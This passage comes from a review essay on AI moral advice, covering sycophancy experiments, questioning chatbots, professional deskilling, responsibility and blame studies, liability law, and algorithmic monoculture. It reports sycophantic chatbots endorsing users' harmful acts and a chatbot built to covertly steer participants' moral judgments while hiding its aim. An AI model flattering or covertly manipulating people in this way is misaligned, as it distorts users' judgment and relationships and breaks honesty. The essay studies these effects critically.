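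That last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Cheng and colleagues counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such an answer for 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. By a rough calculation, models clearly endorsed about a tenth of the harmful acts, which is still a lot.

In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined themselves in one of these Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Approval made people more certain they had been right and less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

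| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply from AI | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, source varied | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. In the experiment that varied the source of the reply, half the participants thought a person had written it. They trusted it more, but it influenced them no more than the same reply from an AI.

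People rated the approving chatbot's answers as higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use it again, and many described it as "objective" or "fair". A company that trains its model on users' ratings would therefore tend to make it more approving, even if nobody there wanted that.

The experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of the user, so they can't show how much of the difference was due to sycophancy. Some of it may have come from criticism making people sorry rather than approval making them stubborn. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

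More apologies aren't obviously better, either. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had agreed that the person was in the wrong, but in the live chats nobody knew who was at fault. A person whose brother really had cheated them could have talked to the disapproving chatbot and ended up apologising to him.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people considered conflicts with either the neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more or see that person's side less than those who used the neutral one. This partly contradicts Cheng and colleagues, but the measures were different, and a person can understand why their sister is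 angry without feeling any need to call her.

The same team ran the longest experiment so far on personal advice from AI. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or talked every other day to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about matters such as relationships and habits. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong (d = 0.01). By a rough calculation, the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect, so three weeks of agreement didn't make people noticeably more sure of themselves in general.

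It did make them slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. That could matter more for moral judgment than any single flattering answer, because friends and relatives are the people most likely to say "you were out of line", and someone who stops asking them hears it less often. But the participants spent no less time with other people, so the experiment only suggests this risk.

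Better behaviour from developers wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because users can choose which AI to use. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Chatbots that ask questions

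A chatbot can also be set up to make people doubt themselves. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had GPT-4.1 lead 200 people through a 12-minute conversation about intellectual humility. Participants explained the idea in their own words, applied it to situations the chatbot described, and then thought of their own examples. The chatbot's replies were one or two sentences long, and each ended with one open question. Another 200 people talked to the same model for 12 minutes about firefighters, American healthcare, or cats and dogs.

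On a seven-point questionnaire, humility rose by 0.26 points in the first group and 0.07 in the second. The 0.19-point difference was still there two weeks later. In the first group, 14.5% of people improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% in the second. It is striking that a change from 12 minutes of conversation lasted two weeks, because humility is usually very stable and even a five-week philosophy course had failed to raise it consistently.

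But the change is small. Mahjabin and Baten report an effect size of 0.46, which they call moderate, but they seem to have divided the difference by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores themselves, the usual way to calculate d, gives about 0.25.

Participants also rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." The chatbot had just spent 12 minutes teaching them that wise people accept this, so they may have become humbler, or they may have learned which answers a humble person would give. Mahjabin and Baten rightly point out that no good behavioural test of general humility exists, but the questionnaire does not show whether any participants listened better in their next argument.

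*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper that comes closer to real behaviour, reports two preregistered experiments on disputed American policies, with about 5,000 people. In the first, an AI asked some participants to explain the arguments for their views on gun rules related to mental health. Others wrote down their thoughts, or used an AI that helped them manage their emotions or corrected their grammar. People with extreme positions moved towards the middle more after the AI's questions about their arguments than after any of the alternatives.

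The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared the questions only with grammar correction. Participants with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which is stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer. They felt as in control of their opinions as the people whose grammar the AI had corrected.

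A more moderate view isn't necessarily a better one. In 1850, immediate abolition of slavery was an extreme position in the United States, and a conversation that moderated an abolitionist's view would have made it worse. The transcripts suggest that participants considered other perspectives more, but their arguments didn't get better. The effect was concentrated among people who were unsure to begin with, readily took cues from political leaders, or rarely talked to the other side.

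In the experiments, the effects lasted a month in some cases but not in others, and participants' views on issues they hadn't discussed hardly changed. If the questions had taught people a general skill of examining their own opinions, that skill should have affected their views on the other issues too. It looks more as though people had thought harder about one topic on one occasion.

Group discussion gives a similar result for reasoning about a moral dilemma. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) asked 217 students how a self-driving car should behave when it must endanger either its passenger or ten pedestrians. The students answered alone, discussed the question for ten minutes in groups of three, and answered alone again. In some groups, the third member was secretly GPT-5, and only about a quarter of the students noticed. GPT-5 played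 either a supportive teammate who looked for agreement or a contrarian who questioned everything.

Students gave a reason or a qualification for 86% of their claims in groups with the supportive AI, 77% in groups with the contrarian AI, and 76% in groups without AI. This is weak evidence against Richter's view that people develop critical judgment by meeting resistance, at least over ten minutes among strangers. The contrarian AI may have had a different benefit, since students in those groups appealed modestly more to care for others.

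The students' decisions changed much less than their arguments. About a fifth of all the students changed their answer after the discussion, and whether they did depended mainly on their first choice. The estimated rate was 30% with the contrarian AI, 21% with the supportive AI and 17% without AI, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. More importantly for moral skill, the explanations that students wrote alone afterwards were no more complex in the AI groups than in the others. The supportive AI seems to have improved the conversation, but it did not clearly improve what students could do afterwards.

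All of these chatbots asked questions or raised considerations to make people think, and so did the one that Teng and colleagues built to manipulate participants. It was told to present serious consequences to people it was meant to make stricter, and excuses to people it was meant to make more lenient. It was to do this through questions and comparisons, end each reply with an open question, and never reveal which way it was pushing them. To the participants, it would have looked much like Lara's Socratic adviser.

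This is the best evidence so far against assuming that questions are safer than verdicts. If a chatbot tells the intensive care doctor to stop treatment, she at least knows what advice she is accepting or rejecting. But if it asks five questions about her patient's suffering and none about how certain the prognosis is, she may reach the same conclusion and believe it was entirely her own.

None of these trials settles whether people learn more from advice given as questions than from advice given as verdicts, because none compared the two. The comparison was with small talk in the humility trial, with writing and grammar correction in the Stanford experiments, and with no AI in the student discussions.

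### Evidence of lost skill

Among working professionals, the closest thing to a measurement of the skill loss Vallor fears comes from endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI. After AI had become routine, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

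If the doctors lost that much skill, patients will have been harmed, because any missed adenoma could become cancer. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they were likely to have. The study had only 19 endoscopists and didn't report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at seeing them. An earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, so it is less clear what the doctors would have come to depend on.

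*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says the evidence for lasting loss of skill consists of this one disputed study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. It contrasts these with a larger body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

Experiments on learning can at least compare people under controlled conditions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with the option of asking an AI for help, and then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse on the last puzzles. The researchers set the cost of a request, and people asked more when it cost less, but participants still decided for themselves whether to ask. Weaker solvers probably asked more often, and they would have done worse on the last puzzles even without the earlier help.

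The more useful finding is that how often people asked for help mattered less than how much thinking they still did themselves. Of two people who asked equally often, the one who tried the puzzle first would tend to do better later. This is also only an association, but it fits the advice to write down a view before consulting a chatbot. That habit, discussed so far as a way to resist bad advice, may also help people keep in practice.

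*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Liu and colleagues, which reports that AI help makes people less persistent and worse at working alone. It also cites a 2025 randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues, which found that an AI tutor taught better than active learning in class. The findings are compatible because a tutor is designed to teach the student to do the work, while an assistant is designed to get the work done. A chatbot that recommends whether to stop a ventilator is an assistant in this sense, even if it also gives explanations.

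Moral judgment differs from both colonoscopy and puzzles, so findings from those tasks may not apply to it. The AI in colonoscopy spots suspicious areas for the doctor and marks them on the screen, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a moral question has already noticed the question. The colonoscopy result would apply better to software that scans patients' charts and flags ethical problems, because staff who rely on it might stop spotting the problems it doesn't flag.

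The amount of unaided practice also differs. Endoscopists practise finding adenomas only at work, and where AI is routine they may have its help most of the time. The intensive care doctor might consult a chatbot about one case in a month while making hundreds of small moral judgments without it, such as how bluntly to answer a frightened relative. She is therefore less likely to suffer a general loss of moral skill than someone who asks a chatbot what to do after every quarrel.

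A decline in moral judgment, however, would be much harder to notice. Hospitals can track an endoscopist's detection rate, which fell by six points before anyone knew why, but nobody records how well a doctor weighs a son's account against a daughter's hopes. People losing this skill may also become less able to notice the loss, so researchers would learn little by asking frequent users whether their judgment has got worse.

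No study seems to have tested people's unaided moral judgment after months of taking moral advice from AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the research on moral deskilling consists mainly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is the closest in length, but it was about relationships, and participants talked to a chatbot about ten times.

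A survey comparing frequent users with everyone else wouldn't be enough to show whether AI advice changes moral judgment, because people who often ask for it differ from others before they start. Religious Americans, for example, consult more advisers of every kind. Some people probably ask AI because they already find moral questions difficult, and others because they take them unusually seriously. The first group would make AI advice look harmful and the second would make it look helpful, even if it had changed nobody's judgment.

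## Who feels, bears and is assigned responsibility

AI advice can change who is held responsible for a decision even when it leaves the operator's moral skill intact. How responsible operators feel, how much other people blame them and what the law holds them responsible for can all differ. The intensive care doctor might feel at peace because the chatbot agreed with her, while the daughter blames her for everything and a court finds that she did nothing wrong.

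### Nobody to blame, or too many people to ask

People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this is unfair when the machine learns, because neither of them can predict its behaviour. Society could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility won't cover some of the harm they do.

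This argument fits a self-driving lorry better than an adviser. The doctor can't predict what a chatbot will write, but she reads it before she acts, and she knows what will happen if she stops the ventilator. A gap is more likely if the advice contains an error that she couldn't reasonably have spotted. Suppose the chatbot told her that 2% of patients like hers survive and cited a source that seemed to support this, but the true figure was 20%. Her mistake would be understandable, and the company could say that nobody there could have foreseen that particular error. But the company surely knew that its model sometimes gets figures wrong, so the gap is narrower than it first looks.

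Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the problem is an abundance of responsible people rather than a lack of them. He starts with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on. The parents can demand an explanation, and he owes them one, even if he can only say that he was driving carefully and is sorry.

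Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable in this sense for a harm they caused or helped to cause if they had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. He supports this with an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. Parents who had good reason to take their children to the beach today, but didn't, now have a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. For the lorry driver, part of the next best thing is to explain himself.

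When an AI system contributes to an accident, the engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users may all meet these conditions. Kiener argues that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death. If it took both shots to kill, each still has to answer for the whole death, because a death cannot be divided. A person who contributed more may have a stronger duty to explain, and the victims may reasonably go to that person first. In the ventilator case, the doctor, the company and a hospital that encouraged staff to use the chatbot could all owe the daughter an explanation.

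Matthias and Kiener disagree less than they seem to, because Matthias writes about who deserves to be held liable and Kiener about who has to explain. Both could be right about the false survival rate. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for it and three parties still owe the daughter an explanation.

Kiener's case depends heavily on the example of the lorry driver, and he admits that most philosophers don't count the driver's responsibility as a genuine kind of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver isn't answerable, since the accident reflects nothing about his judgment. Still, the parents seem entitled to an explanation, whatever philosophers call the duty to give it. In practice, though, an abundance of responsible parties might not help the daughter understand what happened. The doctor could say she had relied on a reasonable recommendation, the hospital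 that staff were free to ignore it, and the company that nobody should use its chatbot for medical decisions.

### The person nearest the machine

In practice, the blame often ends up with one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled, which protects the technology.

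One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that cooled the system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and its other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

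Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that people in the control room made things worse, but argues that others had shaped what the operators could see and do. The designers had left out the gauge, and the managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe.

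Elish chose famous accidents and studied how people explained them, so her work can't show how often this happens. It does identify the mismatch to look for, between how much control a person has and how much others think that person has. The intensive care doctor doesn't fit the description well, because she had time to think, talked to the family again, and was free to ignore the chatbot.

A benefits caseworker could be held responsible for decisions she has little control over. Suppose an agency gives her eighty claims a day, shows her an AI recommendation on each, and asks her to justify each one she rejects. She formally makes every decision, but she has about six minutes for each and a strong reason to accept the recommendation. If she follows a wrong recommendation to cut off a disabled man's payments, the letter he receives will carry her name, and the people who set her workload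 may never have to explain it.

### Paying to punish a selfish choice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured blame by letting people spend their own money on punishment. The researchers collected advice from GPT-4 and from 51 people, some of it recommending a selfish option and some a generous one. Then 60 other people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points while 40 went towards offsetting carbon emissions. Some read a piece of advice before choosing, and others read none.

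Finally, 633 Americans judged these choices. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The researchers carried out one punishment for a tenth of the evaluators, so any decision might have cost a real person money. The evaluators didn't read the advice, but they knew what it had recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it. The table shows the average number of points they spent.

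| What the decision-maker did | No advice | After selfish advice | After generous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all 100 points | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Gave up 40 points | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment for a selfish choice from roughly 65p to 52p, while generous advice increased it to about 73p. Leib and colleagues had predicted both effects. Observers can partly blame the adviser when someone follows selfish advice, but a person who acts selfishly after hearing generous advice seems to have made a more deliberate choice.

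Human advice was no better an excuse than AI advice. Evaluators spent 4.35 points on punishing people who had followed selfish human advice and 4.33 on those who had followed selfish AI advice. The researchers had also predicted that human advice would be the better excuse, because people see a human adviser as more responsible. The experiment was large enough that a true difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

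The source of the advice did affect how evaluators divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser in a separate question, which used a scale from 0 to 100. When a decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 38 points to a human adviser and 36 to an AI adviser. Leib and colleagues consider several reasons why this gap didn't show up in the punishments, such as evaluators' reluctance to spend more of their own money. A two-point difference may also be too small to change evaluators' behavior. The researchers had not planned the responsibility analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

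The evaluators couldn't punish the adviser. If they could have fined the person who wrote the selfish advice, they might have punished the person who followed it less, and AI and human advice might then have had different effects. Each evaluator also judged all ten combinations of choice and advice in a row, which must have drawn attention to the advice. A family or a review panel usually judges one decision, so advice may excuse people even less in practice. But judging all ten should also have made any difference between human and AI advisers easier to detect, so the lack of one is more convincing.

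A decision about 40 points for carbon offsets has much lower stakes than one that could end in a death in intensive care. A review panel would also read the chatbot's advice, and would probably be more forgiving of a doctor who followed a good argument than a bad one.

### Sharing a mistake with a machine

In four studies with 1,801 participants, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people tend to hold the human responsible, even when they could blame the machine (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*). People might be expected to blame the machine, since many already distrust AI on moral questions and it can't defend itself.

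Participants read about two teammates at a bank who processed loan applications together. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but nothing in the story indicated which teammate was at fault. The first teammate was always human. The second was a human colleague for half the participants and an AI system for the other half. In some versions participants imagined being the first teammate, and in others they judged an unnamed employee. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two teammates, and the table shows how much they gave to the first.

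| Study and mistake | Person judged | AI teammate | Human teammate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, discrimination | Self | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2, falsified client finances | Someone else | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3, loans too large to repay | Self | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4, discrimination | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4, discrimination | Self | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

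The researchers didn't preregister any of these studies, so they could have chosen their analyses after seeing the data. That matters most for the first study, where the effect was small and only just statistically significant. The others found larger effects in the same direction, across different mistakes and both points of view, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as less autonomous. In their account, an AI system works within limits that people set, while its human teammate can question or override it. In the second study, the average difference in responsibility was 12.2 points, and perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of them. The order of the questions weakens this evidence. Participants rated autonomy just after responsibility, using similar sliders with the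 same two names at the ends, so someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the human may have wanted to give a consistent answer.

Participants were less willing to shift responsibility onto an AI than onto a colleague, but in the first study, those with an AI teammate still gave themselves only 48 points and put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the machine. They were also imagining the situation, and an employee whose job was really at risk might be quicker to blame the software.

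A slider that divides 100 points between two parties also relies on the view Kiener rejects, that responsibility is a fixed total to be shared out. Participants couldn't say that the employee and the bank's managers were both fully responsible, or blame the company that built the AI. Those who believed that software can't be responsible for anything had to give the human all 100 points, however blameless that person seemed. The studies show how people divide blame when a human and a machine are the only options, but they can't show whether a human working with AI gets more blame in total.

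The AI in these stories was a teammate that helped make the decisions, and nobody knew whose action had caused the mistake. With an adviser, everyone knows who decided. This may be why the source of advice made a difference of only two points in the punishment experiment, compared with 7 to 14 points here. When a person clearly made the choice, that person gets most of the responsibility, so the type of partner has less effect.

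### What the operator feels

Advice from an AI may relieve operators of a sense of responsibility about as much as advice from a person does. In the earlier die-rolling experiment by Leib, Köbis and others, participants felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser to the same extent as with a human one.

Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and others, which found that experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. These managers may have been thinking more about blame than about their own feelings. A colleague can confirm having given bad advice and lose some standing for it, but a chatbot has no standing to lose. If the punishment experiment is a good guide, though, the managers overestimate how much a human adviser would protect them, at least from the judgment of strangers.

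An adviser could therefore make people feel less responsible for a decision without greatly reducing the blame they receive from others. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured both for the same decision. A plausible explanation is that the doctor remembers being undecided and feeling surer after she read the recommendation, so she sees the advice as part of the reason the patient died when he did. The daughter, who wasn't there, sees a signed order and a doctor who was free to refuse the advice. Even the evaluators who knew that a decision-maker had followed selfish advice assigned that person more than 60% of the responsibility.

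Timing probably adds to the difference. The doctor feels the relief before she acts, when nobody knows the outcome. Blame comes later, from people who know that the patient died and may have found the clinic letter that she had not seen and the chatbot had not been given.

Feeling less responsible isn't always bad. A doctor who lies awake over every death won't necessarily treat the next patient better, and sharing hard decisions is one reason hospitals have ethics consultations. But feeling responsible also makes people careful. Pilots who felt accountable checked their automation more often, so an AI adviser that makes people feel less responsible may also lead them to check less.

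### What the law holds people to

The doctor's legal position hardly changes when she consults a chatbot. American malpractice cases usually depend mainly on whether the doctor gave the care that a competent doctor would have given, and an AI recommendation is at most evidence about that. Because a chatbot can't consent on anyone's behalf, a court in the ventilator case would probably care more about who had the authority to decide for the patient and whether the doctor had asked them.

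Juries decide many medical liability cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults read about a doctor whose choice of treatment harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. Following a recommendation for standard treatment protected the doctor from liability in participants' judgments. Doctors who rejected a recommendation for unusual treatment and gave standard care got no similar protection.

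In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had spotted the problem than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, they were not clearly less likely to side with the patient than if the radiologist had worked without AI.

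Both experiments concern medical questions that have a correct answer, but a scan can't show a juror whether a doctor should have respected the son's account over the daughter's hopes. Reading a short summary is also much easier than sitting through a trial, where each side would call experts to say what a competent doctor should have done.

Courts have punished lawyers who relied on AI without checking it. In October 2024, an attorney filed documents containing false information after using AI tools, and a judge recommended a fine of $15,000. Fines in similar cases had ranged from $1,000 to $15,000 by early 2025, according to Leib and colleagues. These cases are a poor guide to moral advice, because a lawyer can look up whether a statement is true. They do suggest that a professional gains little by blaming the software in court, at least when checking would have been easy.

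The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to catch the mistakes of AI systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas covered. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system if necessary. The law also names automation bias and requires companies to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

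This duty doesn't bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone the duty until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and until 2 August 2028 for those that fall under its product safety laws. Systems already in use by the relevant date will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For now, organisations that use AI have a vaguer duty to support their staff's "AI literacy", and under the amended text they needn't guarantee any particular level of it.

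The oversight duty may not help the intensive care doctor even in 2028, because a general chatbot that she opens on her own phone probably wouldn't count as high-risk, although a hospital product that recommends treatment could. The duty is much more likely to help a caseworker whose agency buys a system for assessing claims.

Awareness may also have limited effect, since teaching students about automation bias only partly protected them from it in Skitka's simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on AI providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The caseworker's agency sets her quota of eighty claims, and telling her about automation bias won't give her more time for each one. The Act does separately require organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,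 and to support them. Without that support, a duty of human oversight could turn the overseer into a moral crumple zone, because it always makes a named person responsible for catching mistakes.

### Following advice for the record

In the punishment experiment, evaluators were harder on people who had gone against the advice they received than on people who had followed it, whichever choice they had made. They even spent slightly more to punish people who had been generous against selfish advice than people who had been generous without advice. The mock jurors were also harder on a radiologist who had missed something the AI had found. These results suggest that an operator who knows the advice will stay on file has a reason to agree with it, but none of this research tested whether operators follow ethical advice to protect themselves.

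That reason is weak when everyone can see which option is better. People who followed selfish advice lost more than people who received the same advice and were generous anyway, because evaluators cared more about the choice than the advice. If a chatbot recommended ignoring a patient's valid written refusal, the doctor would be foolish to follow that advice for safety's sake.

AI advice may count for much more when people disagree about the right answer. A panel that can't agree on whether a doctor should have stopped a ventilator may judge her by something easier to establish, such as whether she followed the AI's recommendation in the chart. She would then need a good explanation only if she had gone against it. This would tempt her most to defer in the cases where her own judgment matters most and nobody can show that the AI's is better.

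Doctors already face a milder version of this with human ethicists, whose advice is optional but whose notes stay in the chart. But an ethicist can learn why a doctor disagrees and change the note, or record several acceptable options. A system that stores a single verdict on every case would leave the doctor less room to disagree.

Instead of obeying, defensive operators could ask a chatbot privately and mention it only if it agreed with them. They could also reword the case or try another model until they got the answer they wanted, then save only that one. This wouldn't take long, since a model's verdict can change with the wording and different models sometimes disagree. If a doctor did this, the file would show that she had sought advice and followed it. A reviewer would need the discarded conversations to find out that she had decided before asking.

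## Whether shared advisers make moral judgment more uniform

AI advice is most likely to make moral judgment more uniform if most of a profession uses the same system, and American medicine is already moving toward this for clinical questions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French summary of a JAMA study, reports that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked the AI system OpenEvidence 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company now offers hospitals free installation across their whole systems. Doctors who use such a system every day for clinical questions could easily ask it ethical ones too, such as how to resolve a dispute over a ventilator.

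### Differences worth losing and differences worth keeping

If the 74-year-old patient had arrived a week later, another doctor might have been in charge and kept him on the ventilator. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* argues that such variation seems arbitrary and unjust. Whether a patient gets intensive care or palliative care can depend on who is on duty, and families often do not know that another doctor would have decided differently. A shared adviser that led both doctors to the same decision would remove a difference that has nothing to do with the patient.

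*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* defines noise as unwanted random variation in judgment, either between people or in one person over time. Reducing noise is clearly good when experts agree on the right answer. *Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with virtual case-based training* followed 100 junior eye doctors for 12 weeks in a non-randomised study. The half who trained with AI simulations agreed almost perfectly with an expert standard on treatment (a kappa of 0.93), while the half with conventional training reached 0.52. Few people would object to the aim of bringing doctors' treatment decisions closer to an expert standard.

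Moral decisions often have no such standard. *Neurocritical care physicians’ doubt about whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment*, an interview study, accepts that variation between doctors can lead to unequal care but also sees it as an inevitable reflection of human diversity. The doctors interviewed tolerated their colleagues' different views and used them to check whether their own judgment of a case was wrong. That check would be weaker if everyone had consulted the same chatbot, because a colleague's agreement might only reflect the chatbot's advice.

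The best reason to treat two similar patients differently is that they want different things. A shared adviser would help if it reduced the differences in treatment that come from doctors and kept those that come from patients. It would do harm if it suppressed a reasonable minority view, or if it led doctors to overlook patients' wishes or doctors everywhere to make the same mistake.

### One mistake in every hospital

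Suppose 100 hospitals face the same kind of case, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, an average of 10 hospitals get it wrong, with a standard deviation of 3, so the number will usually be between 4 and 16. Now suppose they all follow one adviser that has a 10% chance of being wrong. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is 30, because either all 100 hospitals err or none does.

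Doctors sometimes reject advice, so real hospitals would fall between these extremes. For n hospitals that each err with probability p, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another:

Standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation between hospitals' errors | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |
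| 0.5 | 10 | 21.3 |
| 1 (all follow one adviser) | 10 | 30 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation.

The spread matters even though the average never changes, partly because hospitals notice mistakes by comparing themselves with others. If ten out of 100 hospitals ignore what relatives say about a patient's wishes, the practice looks odd, but if all 100 do it, it looks normal. Second opinions also lose their value. A family that gets a wrong answer at one hospital has a 90% chance of a right one at the next if the hospitals' errors are independent, but no chance if every hospital follows the same adviser.

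A shared adviser has the advantage that a single correction fixes a mistake everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) similarly argues that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove if every firm's decisions come from one algorithm. But someone has to look for the mistake first, and comparing hospitals won't reveal it.

### Lessons from hiring

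Most research on algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than whatever each decision-maker would have used alone. In the paper's model, two firms take turns hiring from the same candidates. If both use the same ranking, the second firm takes the next name on a list that may be wrong, whereas a separate ranking would have added information. The proof doesn't apply directly to hospitals' decisions about life support, because hospitals don't compete for patients in this way when they make them.

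Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of shared algorithms. A common fear is that if firms share an algorithm, an applicant it ranks low will be rejected everywhere. They reply that if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The same reply works for donor kidneys, because the number of organs is fixed. It doesn't work for the ventilator, because the number of patients whose treatment doctors stop isn't fixed, so a hospital with a different adviser could give this patient a second chance.

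They take two other objections more seriously: independent judges pool more information than one judge, and varied decision-makers try things that a single algorithm would not. Medicine has needed such experiments. In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. An adviser that reflected the majority view would have made it harder for the few who disagreed to show that patients could cope with the truth.

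Using different companies' products may not restore variety if the products were built from the same data or model. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that algorithms trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

### How much doctors and models disagree

Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM to compare the priorities of doctors and language models. It consists of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that serve different values. Twenty-five US doctors chose an option in each case, and 12 models answered each case ten times. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option.

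Chandak and colleagues measured the variety of answers to a case by their entropy. If p is the share of answers that favour one option:

Entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The doctors' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models, so each of those models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models were no less consistent in cases that divided the doctors.

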